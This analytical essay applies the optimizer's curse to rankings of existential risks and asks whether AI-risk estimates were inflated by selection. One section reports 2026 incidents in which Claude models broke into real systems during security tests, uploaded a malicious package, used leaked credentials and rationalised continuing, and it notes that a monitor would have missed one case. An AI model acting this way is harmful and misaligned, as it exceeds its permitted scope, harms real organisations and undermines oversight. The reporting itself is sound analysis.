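| Change from the main version | Median overestimate of the top threat |
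|---|---|
| 10 threats instead of 100 | about 1,000 times |
| 1,000 threats instead of 100 | about 1 million times |
| k = 4 instead of 2 | little change |
| k = 1.5 instead of 2 | lower, but still large |
| Error spread one order of magnitude wider | roughly 100 times higher |
| Evaluator underestimates every threat 1,000-fold | still at least 10 times |

The post describes the overestimate as roughly proportional to the number of threats, but its figures rise about a hundredfold from 10 to 100 threats and about tenfold from 100 to 1,000. Its rule for the error spread is also only approximate. The model's formulas imply that halving the spread to one order of magnitude reduces the median overestimate from 60,000 to a little over 100.

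Some of the largest numbers in the post can't be right for the model it describes. In that model, no true probability is below one in ten million and no estimate is above 100%, so no threat can be overestimated by more than a factor of ten million. Yet the post claims that an evaluator who exaggerates every threat 1,000-fold could overestimate the top one by a factor of 100 billion, and it gives a factor of a trillion for a combination of extreme settings. Those runs must have left out the 100% limit.

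The curse can also disappear, leaving the top estimate too low, if there are only ten threats, an error spread of one order of magnitude, a much heavier tail and an evaluator with a strong tendency to underestimate. titotal considers this combination unlikely, and says the true size of the curse could be orders of magnitude above or below the headline figure.

### Why the overestimate is so large

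The optimizer's curse is worst when all the threats are equally dangerous. With 100 such threats, the top estimate would be too high by 2.5 standard deviations of the error on average. If the standard deviation is two orders of magnitude, that is 5.0 orders, or a factor of 100,000. The simulation's overestimate was a factor of 60,000, or 4.8 orders, so the differences in danger among its threats reduced the curse only slightly.

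A power law produces extreme values in ordinary units, but most of the threats drawn from it are close to the minimum. Measured in orders of magnitude, the standard deviation of the true values is 1/((k − 1) ln 10), or 0.43 when k is 2, compared with 2 for the errors. An error can therefore easily move a threat to the top of the list.

titotal argues that a power law is if anything generous to those who make such rankings, since most alternatives have thinner tails and would make the curse worse. That held in the charity simulations, but here the errors multiply the true value, so the spread in orders of magnitude matters more than the tail. Suppose the true probabilities followed a log-normal curve with a spread of two orders of magnitude. The tail would eventually be thinner than the power law's, but the top estimate would be too high by a factor of about 3,500, far less than 60,000.

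Well above the floor, a power-law prior lowers the median by σ²(k − 1) ln 10 orders of magnitude. For k = 2, that is 2.3 orders when the error spread σ is one order and 9.2 when it is two. An estimate of 1% is only five orders above titotal's floor, so the median cannot fall by 9.2. The posterior instead concentrates just above the floor, and the size of the correction depends mostly on how far the assumed floor is from the estimate.

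The next table shows how many times lower than the estimate the posterior median is when an evaluator reports a probability of 1% and k is 2:

| Floor | Error spread of two orders | Error spread of one order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 400 times | 100 times |
| 1 in 10 million | 29,000 times | 200 times |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1.6 million times | 200 times |

With the smaller error, lowering the floor hardly changes the correction once the floor is low enough. With the larger error, lowering it 100-fold makes the correction more than 50 times larger, even though the evaluator has learned nothing new about the threat.

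As the post says, the floor has no effect on the size of the curse in the simulation as a whole, but it matters a great deal to someone correcting a particular estimate. Lowering the floor 100-fold makes every true probability and every estimate 100 times smaller, so the ratio between them stays the same. The top estimate therefore falls from a few percent to a few hundredths of a percent, whereas someone correcting a particular estimate already has that estimate, and it stays the same whichever floor they choose.

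titotal chose the floor so that the simulated top estimates would come out at around 5% and resemble published ones. In effect, this fits the true probabilities to the published estimates after assuming that nearly all the variation between those estimates is error. With a smaller assumed error, the same published figures would have implied larger and more varied true risks.

The post also responds to the complaint that the correction lowers a probability without any new evidence about the threat. It argues that ranking first is itself evidence of an overestimate, just as winning an auction suggests that the bidder overvalued the item. But if the threats are independent and the prior is known, an estimate of 1% needs the same correction whether it ranks first or tenth. The estimate is suspect because it is far above what the prior and the error spread would lead anyone to expect, which makes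 the choice of prior even more important.

### What the median leaves out

The evaluator in this model is as likely to guess too high as too low, but the guesses are still biased upward on average. The error factor has a median of 1 and a mean of exp((2 ln 10)²/2), which is about 40,000. Capping estimates at 100% lowers the average ratio of estimate to truth for a randomly picked threat to about 6,000. Ranking does not contribute to this average, because the threat is picked at random. The headline figure avoids the problem because it is a median, and the median ratio for a randomly picked threat is 1.

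A donor who wants to prevent as many deaths as possible in expectation should use the mean true probability rather than the median, because the mean includes the small chance that a threat is as serious as it looks. A power law with k = 2 has an infinite mean, but the mean here is finite because no probability can exceed 100%. For a threat with an estimate of 1%, the posterior median on titotal's assumptions is about one in three million, and the posterior mean is about one in 85,000. The donor should therefore divide the estimate by about 850 rather than 29,000.

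Ranking the threats is also more useful than the medians suggest. titotal found that looking at more threats made the top one seem far more dangerous while its true probability barely rose, and called the apparent gain almost entirely illusory. The top pick is only about twice as dangerous as a randomly chosen threat by the median, but about 25 times as dangerous by the mean, with a mean probability of roughly one in 25,000. Most of that mean comes from the rare runs in which a truly serious threat ranks first.

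### Whether true risks differ more and errors are smaller

The commenter dan.pandori thought the choice of settings fully explained the result. In the simulation, true risks run from about one in ten million to one in 100,000, while the estimates cover about eight orders of magnitude or more. He considered the first range much too narrow and the second probably too wide. Another commenter, Jack_S, objected that the model leaves out serious threats by assumption. The formula supports this objection. Before the evaluator has looked at anything, there is only about a one in 1,000 chance that any of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more.

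Clara Torres Latorre pointed out that widening the range of true risks by adding more threats would not help, because every new threat is another chance for a huge error. The exponent has to change instead, so titotal reran the model with k = 1.5 and an error spread of 1.5 orders of magnitude. In one run, the true risks covered seven orders of magnitude and the evaluator overestimated the top threat about 10,000-fold. Over many runs, the median overestimate was still more than 100-fold.

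The discount formula gives 2.25 × 0.5 × ln 10, or 2.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 390. That agrees with the rerun, and it is less than a hundredth of the original overestimate. The mean changes even more. For a reported probability of 1% and a floor of one in ten million, the corrections are:

| k | Error spread, in orders of magnitude | Median is lower than the estimate by | Mean is lower than the estimate by |
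|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 29,000 times | 850 times |
| 2 | 1 | 200 times | 14 times |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 310 times | 3 times |

In the last row, a donor who cares about expected value should read 1% as about 0.37%. The discount for the mean is σ²(k − 1.5) ln 10 orders of magnitude, which is zero when k is 1.5, so the figure is below 1% only because probabilities are capped at 100%. Under this prior, there is about a 27% chance that at least one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more. The rerun shows that the optimizer's curse still occurs in the typical case under milder settings, but not that a donor should cut her estimate 100-fold.

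The commenters and titotal could not settle which settings were right, and a list of estimates cannot settle it either. Suppose the true probabilities are log-normal and the 100 estimates have a total spread of 2.05 orders of magnitude, as in the main version. That total could come from many combinations of real differences and errors:

| Error spread | Spread of true risks | Typical overestimate of the top threat |
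|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.43 | 80,000 times |
| 1.5 | 1.4 | 570 times |
| 1.0 | 1.8 | 17 times |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 times |

An evaluator who could see only the estimates would get the same kind of list in every row.

Economists who compare schools can tell such cases apart because they can measure the size of their errors, whereas nobody can calculate a standard error for the probability that a threat will end humanity. *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026) reviews methods that use the known noise in each estimate to work out how much the true values differ. In its data on elementary schools in Charlotte, North Carolina, the estimated effects of schools on test scores have a standard deviation of 0.121. The average standard error, calculated from the pupils' scores, is 0.052. Noise therefore accounts for a little under a fifth of the variance, and most of the differences between schools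 are real.

titotal instead used disagreement between experts, which can mislead in either direction. If everyone shares the same mistake, the error is larger than the disagreement, as titotal acknowledges. But if people make different mistakes, combining their answers cancels some of the error, as dan.pandori argued. Suppose half the variance of each person's error is shared by everyone and half is independent. Averaging many people's estimates on the logarithmic scale would then reduce the error spread from 2 orders of magnitude to 1.4 and lower the median overestimate in the main version from about 60,000 times to about 2,000 times.

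dan.pandori admitted that his case for small errors was weak and rested mainly on how implausible the results looked. Arepo, another commenter, saw no reason to expect small errors, since some people put certain risks close to 100% and others may be overlooking dangers entirely. He mentioned the recent rise in concern about mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules. titotal replied that answers to some survey questions differ by 11 orders of magnitude, and expects people's guesses to vary more than the true risks do.

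### Power laws within one hazard and between hazards

The argument for using a power law is an analogy. The sizes of earthquakes, floods, wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow power laws over some range, and the probability of causing extinction is also a measure of danger, so it might follow one too. titotal does not consider this argument very strong.

Even within a single type of hazard, event sizes often do not follow a plain power law. Corral and González applied one fitting method to records of earthquakes, sinkholes, wildfires, tropical cyclones, rainfall and exploding meteors. Only the meteors and Californian earthquakes followed a plain power law all the way to the largest events. Cyclones and rainfall followed one only over a limited range. A truncated log-normal curve fitted sinkholes and wildfires better, although wildfires also followed a power law over some ranges.

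The exponent also depends on what one measures. If the diameters of asteroids follow a power law with k = 4, their volumes, which grow as the cube of the diameter, follow one with k = 1 + (4 − 1)/3 = 2. Corral and González report that earlier studies found exponents from 2.4 to more than 4 for the lengths and diameters of geological features, but mostly between 1 and 2 for the severity of natural disasters. titotal takes 2 to 3 as the normal range and describes 2 as the dangerous end of it. Judging by the studies of disasters, 1.5 would be just as defensible. An extinction probability is neither a length nor a severity, so it is hard to say which of these exponents applies.

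The post mentions a deeper difficulty. A power law for earthquakes describes how often small and large earthquakes happen, but the simulation requires a comparison of the overall danger from earthquakes with the danger from nuclear war, pandemics and AI. Each hazard is represented in that comparison by a single number, which depends on how likely its largest events are.

If deaths from a hazard follow a power law with exponent k, the chance that an event killing at least 10,000 people would kill all eight billion is one in 900 when k is 1.5, one in 800,000 when k is 2, and one in 700 million when k is 2.5. Small differences between hazards' exponents therefore make their extinction risks differ by many orders of magnitude. In titotal's model, by contrast, nine in ten threats lie within a factor of ten of each other.

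Two Effective Altruism Forum posts that extrapolate from past death tolls found this kind of variation. *Can a war cause human extinction?* suggests that a curve fitted only to the deadliest wars would give an extinction risk orders of magnitude below a published figure of 0.03%, but still many orders of magnitude above the risk from terrorism. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* concludes that the tail of the distribution for pandemics falls too slowly to make the risk astronomically small. These results favour dan.pandori's view that true risks differ by much more than a factor of 100. But they extend the curves far beyond any recorded event, so some of the variation between them is also error. The method also can't be applied to a technology with no history of disasters.

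MaxReith, a commenter who found the power law reasonable, offered some evidence that does compare different causes. In the United States, 22 causes of death each account for 1% to 10% of deaths, and many more account for much smaller shares. This supports the idea that a few causes matter far more than the rest, but it doesn't establish an exponent for extinction risks. The count also depends on how finely statisticians divide diseases into categories.

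### Speculative and grounded threats

In another version of the simulation, titotal gave the estimates for 50 "grounded" threats an error spread of one order of magnitude and those for 50 "speculative" threats a spread of two. All the true probabilities came from the same power law. In the median case, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded threat was actually four times as dangerous. MaxReith noted that in the main version an evaluator can't do better than pick the highest estimate. In this version she can do better by picking the top grounded threat, even when a speculative one has a much higher estimate.

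titotal compares the factor of 175 with Ord's list, which puts the risk from AI at 100 times the risk from nuclear war. Someone who accepted both figures, but thought the one for AI much less certain, could reasonably conclude that nuclear war was the greater danger.

The gap is smaller for a donor who compares means rather than medians. From the model's formulas, the mean true probability is about one in 22,000 for the top grounded threat and one in 40,000 for the top speculative one, so the evaluator still does better with the grounded threat, by a factor of a little under two.

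The result also depends on drawing both kinds of threat from the same distribution. Hull and Kolesár call this assumption precision independence, meaning that how accurately something can be measured is unrelated to its true value. They warn that it can be a strong assumption even for schools, because better schools may attract more pupils, which makes their estimates more precise. There is reason to doubt it for threats to humanity too, because people have lived with asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, which makes the estimates of those risks more reliable and suggests that the risks are low. A new technology has no such record, so the estimate is less certain and there is less reason to think the danger is small. If speculative threats were typically four times as dangerous as grounded ones, the two top picks in titotal's median case would be equally dangerous. If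 they were typically 40 times as dangerous, the naive evaluator would usually be right to put the speculative threat first.

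## Whether estimates of AI risk were inflated by selection

The simulation's 60,000-fold overestimate applies to AI only if AI was chosen the way the simulated threats were, for having the highest of many noisy estimates. The history of concern about AI partly fits that description. But people have kept collecting evidence about AI since they singled it out, and the optimizer's curse does not affect evidence that played no part in the choice.

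### How AI came to be singled out

In 1999 Yudkowsky ranked a war fought with nanotechnology, rather than AI, as the greatest threat to humanity, and he expected it by 2015. In the podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk*, Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that Yudkowsky thought only a superhuman AI could protect people from self-replicating nanobots, so he founded an institute to build one. According to Thorstad, Yudkowsky later decided that such an AI was itself the danger, and the institute, now called MIRI, began working to prevent its creation.

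This early choice then spread, according to the simulation's author. Yudkowsky's followers, known as rationalists, began mixing closely in the late 2000s with effective altruists, who became the most influential group ranking existential risks. If the founders had overestimated the danger of AI, everyone who learned from them could have picked up the same error. That would explain why AI appears near the top of almost every list, even though the simulation usually produces a different winner each time it runs. The author suggests that if history had gone differently, people worried about alien invasions might have shaped the movement instead.

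People with high estimates are also more likely to join the field, stay in it and recruit others. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. It surveyed the audience before a public event on the subject at Harvard, and they put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 50.5% on average. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The paper attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend, and partly to differences in wording and progress in AI between the two surveys.

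Sceptics have little reason to publish. Thorstad told Pierson and Gibert that two journals had rejected his paper criticising arguments that AI systems will seek power. One editor worried that publishing even a critical paper would lend the subject legitimacy. Thorstad said that colleagues thank him for this work but do not think it belongs in a research journal. If many academics feel the same way, people who are already worried about AI will write most of the literature.

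Agreement among people who learned from one another is weaker evidence than it seems. The founders may still have been right, since a correct early insight would have spread through the same channels.

### Arguments can be selected too

Defenders of the AI estimate can reply that nobody chose AI from a numerical ranking. Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a very capable system with the wrong goals would be hard to stop. Ord published his list of probabilities in 2020, long after many effective altruists had taken up AI safety. The simulation, with its hundred threats and a separate estimate for each, is a poor model of how they came to choose it.

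The optimizer's curse applies even when nobody writes down numbers. Someone who considers several stories about the end of the world and finds one most convincing has picked the highest of several unreliable impressions. An unnoticed flaw can make an argument more convincing, so the winning argument is likely to contain more such flaws than a typical one. Any probability she then bases on that impression will be too high for the same reason. Selection also affects people who only ever gave an estimate for AI, because others asked them about AI, and not about supervolcanoes, after deciding that AI was a serious threat.

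A sound argument should persuade at least some well-informed sceptics. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 tested this with 169 participants, including specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting what other participants would say. Very few people changed their minds. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12%, while the superforecasters' was about 2%.

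A later project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%.

The two groups' failure to converge weakens the claim that argument alone justifies a high estimate. But it does not show that the sceptics were right, since they failed to persuade the other side too. Both groups seem to have relied heavily on beliefs they held before the discussion began.

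### Disagreement between people and error in the pooled figure

The other common reply is that the simulated evaluator worked alone, whereas real estimates can combine the views of hundreds of people. But pooling does not remove the mistakes those people share, so the spread of answers in a survey cannot measure the error in the combined estimate.

The survey questions also cover different outcomes. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include lesser disasters. Estimates can vary widely with the outcome even within one group. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts gave forecasts in May and June 2026. Their median chance of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 62%. For a catastrophe that kills more than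 a tenth of humanity by then, it was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, using a threshold of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) asked 241 language models the question put to researchers in 2023 and compared the answers.

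| Who answered | Outcome | Estimate | Spread or uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Middle 90% of answers: 0% to 70% |
| Saeri and colleagues: 272 experts, late 2025 | A million deaths or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years | Mean 21.5% | 95% interval for the mean: 16.9% to 26.4% |
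| Forecasting Research Institute: AI experts, mid-2026 | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid | Fivefold difference between scenarios |
| Kauk: 241 language models, November 2026 | Same as for the AI researchers | Median 10% | Middle 90% of answers: 3.5% to 15.8% |

The researchers' 1,321 answers average 16.2%, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The standard error is therefore about 0.6 points (23 divided by the square root of 1,321), so the survey measured average opinion among people like those who answered to within about 1.2 points either way. If they all relied on the same mistaken premise, the average could still be ten times too high as an estimate of the risk.

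The language models' answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did, but Kauk does not treat them as independent judgments. The models probably learned from the same published surveys and arguments, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. Adding answers from another thousand models trained on the same material would make the average more stable but not more accurate.

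The selection of people may also have inflated estimates of AI risk to some degree. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey of AI researchers and its organisers' connections with effective altruism. Those connections could affect the survey's wording or the selection of respondents, but they would not make 1,321 researchers share the organisers' views. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers ran another round in 2024, although Kauk's November 2026 comparison still uses the 2023 answers.

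Experts are also unsure of their own answers. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that this uncertainty accounts for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts, and disagreement between experts for the other half. Recruiting more experts would make the median steadier but would not make each expert less uncertain about whether a catastrophe is coming.

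The estimate also depends on how the answers are combined. In the adversarial collaboration, the ordinary average of the two groups' figures is about 10%, while the geometric mean is about 1.5%. A donor who maximises expected value has reason to prefer the ordinary average if she thinks either group might be right, but that average depends almost entirely on the higher figure.

Short-term forecasts provide a rare direct measure of the errors in pooled forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked 38 of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions against what happened. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation of individual performance, although extending the current trend did at least as well. Large errors shared across forecasters remained after pooling. The superforecasters' median for carbon dioxide captured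 from the air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, and the specialists' was 0.60. The true figure was 0.01, so the medians were 32 and 60 times too high after only two years. For the cost of green hydrogen, the pooled forecasts were about half the actual figure.

The institute singled out these results as surprises, so typical errors were probably smaller. But the carbon figures are wrong by 1.5 and 1.8 orders of magnitude, close to the simulation's assumed spread of two orders of magnitude. There is no obvious reason why a pooled estimate of something that has never happened would avoid errors that large.

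### Evidence gathered after the choice

The best defence of current estimates accepts that selection inflated the early ones but relies on evidence gathered since. That evidence can check the early estimates, just as a company can run a new trial of the drug that did best in its first round. The new trial's result needs no correction for selection, however many drugs the company first tested.

In the earlier example of 30 speculative charities, the highest estimate averaged about 456 lives per million dollars, while the true value of the charity with that estimate averaged 91. A new study of that charity with independent, unbiased errors would give 91 on average. Similarly, the behaviour of a language model in 2026 could not have influenced anyone who chose AI as a cause in the early 2000s, so people have to give that behaviour its full weight as evidence, whatever mistakes led them to AI.

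New evidence removes the bias caused by selection, but it can be wrong by chance, so an evaluator still has to shrink the estimate. Suppose a second study also finds 456 lives. With a prior centred on zero, a prior spread of 100 and an error spread of 200 in each study, the expected true value is 152 lives. Four studies that all found 456 would raise it to 228, half the measured figure.

The defence also requires errors in the new evidence to be independent of the old ones. Suppose the early estimate of AI risk was 1,000 times too high, and that later estimates have the same error spread in orders of magnitude. A later estimate then inherits, on average, a share of the early error equal to the correlation between them:

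| Correlation between early and later errors | Typical overestimate in the later figure |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.25 | 6 times |
| 0.5 | 32 times |
| 0.75 | about 180 times |
| 1 | 1,000 times |

If someone reads the original arguments and multiplies the same chain of guesses, the error in her estimate may have a correlation close to 1 with the error in the original, even if her estimate is recent. The correlation is much lower for a measurement of what AI systems do. Most published probabilities fall somewhere between these cases, because forecasters have seen new systems but still use old arguments to connect them with extinction.

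Finally, people must report the new evidence whatever it shows. If ten teams look for dangerous behaviour and only the one with the most alarming result publishes, selection biases the evidence again. Studying AI more than other threats can make comparisons between them unfair, though it does not itself create this bias.

### What is new about AI's capabilities

The evidence that AI has advanced quickly meets these conditions well, because forecasters in a tournament recorded their predictions in 2022. In July 2025 AI systems achieved gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. The tournament also covered climate technology, where progress was slower than forecast, so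 nobody picked the questions to make technology look fast.

Someone who gave the two groups' views of AI progress equal credit in 2022 should now favour the specialists' views by almost four to one, based on the Olympiad result alone. That result gives little reason to favour the specialists' estimates of extinction by the same ratio, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risk.

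The 2026 panel considered a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, and a rapid one, in which AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. They attribute about 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI in the slow scenario and about two-thirds in the rapid one, so AI's place at the top of the list depends partly on how fast it advances.

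By these experts' figures, the risk is five times as high if progress is rapid as it is if progress is slow. That difference comes from their beliefs about what very capable AI would do, which benchmark scores do not test.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

Evidence about how AI systems behave is more directly relevant to the disputed part of the argument. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

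In the most worrying case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used leaked credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that the network was simulated, despite plenty of evidence that it was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the network was real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

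Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. One type of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify the activity as causing no real harm.

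The UK government's AI Security Institute found related behaviour in its own tests, where it had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

These cases support one premise of the original argument, that a capable system may do serious harm while pursuing a task its users gave it. They also show that developers can miss this tendency beforehand. But in its four incidents, Anthropic found no coordination between models, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The models were carrying out cyberattack exercises without the safeguards used in the public versions. A catastrophe would require far more damage than this, and people would have to be unable to stop the system.

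Suppose, for illustration, that such incidents are three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. A donor who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% should then raise it to about 3%, while one who had corrected her estimate down to one in a million should raise it to three in a million. She would need eight or nine independent pieces of evidence of the same strength to get back to 1%. The four incidents are not four independent pieces, because they involved related models and tests from the same outside partner.

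### Whether people looked selectively

Anthropic searched for these incidents because it was worried about them, but it also reported how widely it looked, which makes its findings more informative than a collection of striking anecdotes. It first scanned about 141,000 test records. After finding that this scan had missed an incident, it scanned about 481 million, had Claude review 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as severe. The reliability of this search still depends on Claude recognising misconduct by other versions of Claude.

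In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic built the test around a situation in which Mythos 5 had already failed, so some of the apparent improvement may come from selection. Mythos 5 also did worst in tests based on incidents at other companies, so selection is less likely to explain the whole gap.

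METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe as of July 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with the claim as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's training or safeguards were good. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

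The review provides no evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe this century and little evidence against one, because it covers particular models and the main reason for reassurance will weaken as models improve. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists sudden changes in capabilities and behaviour with scale as a possibility. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they checked its reasoning more than they collected new data.

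A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low. It added that these models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. METR had much wider access for this work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers.

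Selective disclosure can make the public evidence look too reassuring. Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples, withheld from the public report, that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A sceptic who adjusts for the extra attention that alarming results get should also adjust for companies keeping some of those results private.

### Thorstad's case that the evidence is too thin

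Thorstad thinks that estimates of existential risk go far beyond what the evidence can support. He told Pierson and Gibert that a forecast combines a signal from the truth, random noise, and the biases of the forecaster and her community. When a question is very hard and a community's members mostly talk to one another, he expects the signal to be tiny. He thinks the rational response would be to ignore such a forecast almost completely, but that people take it as the product of reasons and evidence. He is therefore reluctant to give his own numbers, though he has said they would be a couple of orders of magnitude below Ord's estimate of one in six for all existential risks this century.

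He says his account predicts the wide spread of survey answers. But noisy individual answers can still have a useful average if their errors are independent. He also has to show that people share a bias, and the common origins of the field are better evidence for that than the spread is.

Pierson and Gibert raised the possibility that a few true warnings are hidden among thousands of false ones. Thorstad replied that what matters is how often people would recognise a true warning and how often they would mistake a false one for true. Suppose one warning in 1,000 is true, and that careful people accept 90% of the true ones and 5% of the false ones. A warning they accept then has only about a 2% chance of being true. If a second, fully independent check is just as accurate and also supports the warning, the chance rises to about 25%, and a third raises it to about 85%. The dispute is over whether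 work on AI since the early 2000s includes any such independent checks, or mostly consists of the same people repeating the first check.

Thorstad also objects to what he calls "regression to the inscrutable". People once thought that asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change or nuclear war might well end humanity. Closer study suggested that each was unlikely to, and people shifted their concern to threats that are harder to study. He thinks repeated false alarms should have lowered estimates for the remaining threats too.

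Someone who gives five threats a 2% chance each might later learn that four are negligible. If she has strong independent grounds for a total risk of 10%, she should raise the fifth to 10%. Without such grounds, the fifth should stay at 2%, or fall if her estimates of the other four suggest that she generally exaggerates dangers. How far it should fall depends on how similar the threats are. The long geological record that reassures people about asteroids is not direct evidence about AI, but a habit of overrating frightening stories could inflate estimates of both risks.

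In a 2025 interview with Haimes, who hosts an AI safety podcast, Thorstad gave another reason for suspicion. One influential argument was that AI would improve itself at an accelerating rate until it was vastly more intelligent than people. When he criticised it, some people said they had only meant that AI would keep improving, and others said that better arguments had replaced it. He accepts that a weaker claim may be true but thinks it needs its own defence. If people's estimate of the probability of catastrophe stays the same when they replace one argument with another, the estimate may never have depended on the arguments.

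His strongest historical example is the move from nanotechnology to AI, since the predicted nanotechnology disaster never came. But self-replicating nanobots never appeared, whereas AI has reached several milestones sooner than most forecasters expected and has begun to show some of the misbehaviour that early writers warned about. The lack of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence either way. Even in the rapid scenario, the 2026 panel's median chance of one by 2030 was only 1%, so several more quiet years would not surprise people who put the risk over the century at 10%.

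## A corrected comparison of AI safety with global health spending

Suppose a donor is choosing between an AI safety project and a bed-net charity. An evaluator estimates that, per dollar, the AI project does 100 times as much good as the benchmark and the nets do 10 times as much. These numbers are illustrative.

The evaluator gives the chance of catastrophe an error spread of 0.5 orders of magnitude and the value at stake another 0.5, which is reasonable if she counts people now alive and perhaps their children. She gives tractability, the share of the risk that a dollar removes, a full order of magnitude. If the three errors are independent, their variances add:

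σ = √(0.5² + 1² + 0.5²) = √1.5, or about 1.22 orders of magnitude

Two-thirds of that variance comes from tractability. Learning the exact chance of catastrophe would reduce the total spread only to 1.12, while halving the error in tractability would reduce it to 0.87.

For simplicity, this calculation uses a log-normal prior centred on the benchmark, with a spread of one order of magnitude. The weight on the AI estimate is 1/(1 + 1.5), or 0.4. The claimed 100 times the benchmark is two orders of magnitude above it, which shrinks to 0.8, so the posterior median is about 6 times the benchmark. The remaining variance is 0.4 × 1.5, or 0.6, so the mean is above the median by ½ × 0.6 × ln 10, or 0.69 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 4.9. The posterior mean is therefore about 31 times the benchmark.

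The estimate for nets has an error spread of 0.3 orders of magnitude and a weight of 0.92. Shrinkage lowers its median from 10 to about 8, and its mean is about 10. The nets have a higher median than the AI project (8 versus 6) but a lower mean (10 versus 31). There is a 44% chance that the AI project is better.

### Whether to rank by the mean or the median

A risk-neutral donor, who cares only about the expected amount of good, should use the mean and fund the AI project. The median is generally a poor guide for her. For example, it would assign no value to a 49% chance of eradicating malaria, because failure is more likely than not.

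People who object to using the mean often point out that much of it comes from unlikely, very high outcomes. In this example, the AI project has a 5% chance of doing more than about 120 times as much good as the benchmark, and those outcomes account for 55% of the mean. The log-normal curve was chosen for convenience, and no one has checked whether it describes values that high, so a donor can reasonably trust the middle of her distribution more than its upper end.

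Another objection is that expected value is most persuasive when luck evens out. A funder of many unrelated projects will get a total close to the sum of their expected values. But AI safety grants all depend on the same unknown chance of catastrophe, and the outcome is settled only once, so a donor could fund a hundred of them and still achieve nothing. A risk-neutral donor won't mind this, but many donors would accept a lower expected value for a better chance of doing some good.

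### A larger claim and stricter priors

This prior has a mean of 14 times the benchmark, which is more than the nets claim. A stricter prior lowers the centre to 0.07, so that the average option only equals the benchmark. Another way to be stricter is to leave the centre at 1 and halve the prior spread, on the view that few options are far better than the benchmark. The table gives the posterior median and then the mean, in multiples of the benchmark:

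| Prior | AI claim of 100 | AI claim of 10,000 | Nets claim of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre 1, spread 1 | 6.3 / 31 | 40 / 195 | 8.3 / 10.3 |
| Centre 0.07, spread 1 | 1.3 / 6.3 | 8.1 / 40 | 6.6 / 8.3 |
| Centre 1, spread 0.5 | 1.9 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 6.6 | 5.4 / 6.5 |

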